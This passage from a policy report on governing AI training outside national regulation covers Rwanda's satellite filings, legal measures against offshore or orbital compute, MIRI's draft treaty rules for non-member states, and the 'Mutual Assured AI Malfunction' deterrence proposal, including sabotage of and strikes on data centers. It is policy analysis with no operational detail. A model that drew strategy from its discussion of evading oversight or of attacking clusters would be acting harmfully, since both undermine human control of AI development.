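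### Rwanda's satellites

The nearest equivalent in space is Rwanda's filing for a satellite constellation called Cinnamon-937. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, received it on 21 September 2021. Fourmilab's *Rwanda Files to Operate 327,320 Satellite Constellation* (2021) quotes the filing's description of 27 groups of orbits, 26 of which would have 12,960 satellites each. Those 26 groups alone would total 336,960 satellites, so the published total of 327,320 is probably a mistake.

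Space in Africa's *Rwanda has submitted ITU filing for 27 orbital shells of 327,320 satellites* (2021) reports that an earlier filing, made in August under the name of a company, Marvel Space Communications, was unsuccessful. Space Intel Report found that other African space officials were also surprised. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who tracks satellites, guessed that the purpose was to keep Americans from claiming all of low orbit.

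E-Space, a private company founded by the satellite entrepreneur Greg Wyler, had filed for more than 300,000 satellites through Rwanda by August 2022, according to Advanced Television's *Wyler now involved with 400,000+ satellites* (2023). It launched three test satellites in May 2022, and in November it joined Saudi Arabia's satellite registry, which let it offer communications there.

A state can welcome a foreign company's paperwork without promising it lax supervision. Space Intel Report quotes an official at Rwanda's space agency who called Rwandan regulation "competitive on the global scale" and contrasted Rwanda's filing with SpaceX's failure, at the time, to get full American approval for nearly 30,000 satellites. His remarks sound like an advertisement for a flag of convenience, but a colleague insisted that Rwanda wanted strict rules on safety and debris, according to *Rwanda still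 wants 300,000+ satellites* (Forrester, 2022).

The ITU filing also gave Rwanda less authority than registering a ship would, because it claims only frequencies and orbits. Jurisdiction comes from registering the satellite, which Rwanda could do only if it took part in the launch and the country with the rocket or launch site agreed. Few countries can launch hundreds of tonnes of computing equipment, and none of them is a small state looking for registration fees. Choosing a lenient state is therefore much harder for a satellite than for a ship.

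### What other governments may lawfully do

A government that objects to a run can use some of the same measures wherever the chips are.

| Measure | Cluster in a permissive state | Flagged ship on the high seas | Ship without a flag | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before launch |
| Impose sanctions | On the host, owner and lenders | On the owner, insurer and flag state | On the owner and insurer | On the owner and registering state |
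| Close its market to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse services | Maintenance, software | Port entry, satellite links | Port entry, satellite links | Launches, ground stations |
| Inspect on site | With the host's consent | With the flag state's consent, apart from a few exceptions | Any warship may board and search | No right to visit |

Trade agreements may limit some of these sanctions, and governments disagree about how far one country can punish foreigners for dealing with another country. Armed force is generally unlawful in all four settings unless the UN Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself.

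The main legal difference is in the last row. A ship without a flag is the easiest for other states to act against, because they can do more to it without anyone's permission than to a cluster in Abu Dhabi.

Operators are also more likely to use permissive states than stateless places. Chinese companies have already rented large clusters in Southeast Asia to get around American chip restrictions, while nobody is known to have trained a large model at sea or in orbit. An operator who wants loose rules has no reason to pay for a ship or a rocket while a capable state offers such rules on land. Permissive states are therefore very likely to remain the larger gap in regulation until 2030, and probably until 2035.

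That could change if the capable states all agreed to limit training. An operator would then need to find a small state that had stayed out, and a ship would let it operate under that state's law without relying on its electricity. How much this helped the operator would depend on how the agreement's members treated non-members.

### States outside a treaty

MIRI's draft treaty, which would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, has detailed rules for countries that do not join. Scher and colleagues consider these rules essential. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but let others continue, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

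The first measure is to cut off supply. Members normally could not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the treaty, and would need approval to sell outsiders other advanced chips. People in non-member states could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor their use. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end these rentals too. They hope the rules will encourage states to join, since only members could own large clusters without other members objecting.

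Members would also use their intelligence services to look for forbidden training in non-member states. The draft encourages but does not require them to cooperate in this. If they found a forbidden run, they would normally start with sanctions, visa bans, restrictions on assets or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the cluster with a cyberattack, seize it or bomb it.

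The draft limits such attacks. The attacker would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or replace a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The treaty's Executive Council would review the attack but would not have to approve it first.

A state could leave the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving is hard to prevent, as North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed.

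The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so the threshold for an attack is much lower than that word suggests. A company in a non-member state that rented $2 million worth of computing time could give other countries grounds to act against it, although the draft also requires any attack to be necessary and proportionate.

The legal basis is also weak. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments stretch this to attacks that are about to happen, but a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The members' promise not to retaliate would not bind the country they attacked.

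Taiwan might be the most important place outside the treaty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which international inspectors visit even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

This draft needs few separate rules for the sea and orbit. The ban on chip sales covers anyone outside a member state, so the operator of a ship under a non-member's flag could not buy chips openly. Members must also prevent forbidden training throughout their jurisdiction, including on their ships and satellites. One suggested standard would require that inspectors be able to reach a declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Satellites could never meet that standard, and ships in mid-ocean usually could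 not.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty might not need such strong enforcement. If political leaders all understood that a race to superintelligence could cause a war, fear of that war might be enough to stop them from racing. This might work between Washington and Beijing, but it is less convincing for a small host that doesn't believe in the danger or expects the larger powers to bear the consequences.

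### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally attacks on other targets. The threat of this response is meant to deter states from making such a bid.

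MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes two main objections. The first is that rivals may not see a violation in time. Hendrycks has suggested that the red line should be using thousands of AI systems to do AI research without human help. He expects this to take months and to be visible from outside. MIRI replies that it could happen faster, and that a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI points out that a state's threat is credible only if it can already detect violations.

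The second objection is that sabotage delays a project without stopping it. Developers can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the role-playing exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither managed to halt the other's. This is weak evidence, as MIRI acknowledges, because there were few exercises and the scenarios were invented.

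*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on threatening them with missiles. It still considers deterrence a promising way to slow a race, especially if a catastrophe seemed close. Supporters of MAIM reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that security officials will understand the stakes, and that even a country's allies would worry about losing control of an AI system that designs its own successors.

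MIRI prefers red lines that are easier to monitor, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. This would address much of the first objection but not the second. MIRI's draft treaty also relies on sabotage and air strikes as a last resort. A strike on a large cluster could leave its owner with a saved copy of the model and enough chips elsewhere to continue.

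MAIM also fits permissive states poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly have the United States and China in mind, and want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. The UAE is not a superpower, but it has access to chips. Stargate UAE would also have American tenants, so sabotaging it would mean attacking both the UAE and several American companies. The UAE's reported plan to disperse its sites and put some underground would make attacks harder.

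A barge is much easier to attack because the whole cluster is in one hull, far from any city, and the flag state may have no navy. A cluster in orbit would be spread across many satellites, which an attacker would have to disable one by one.
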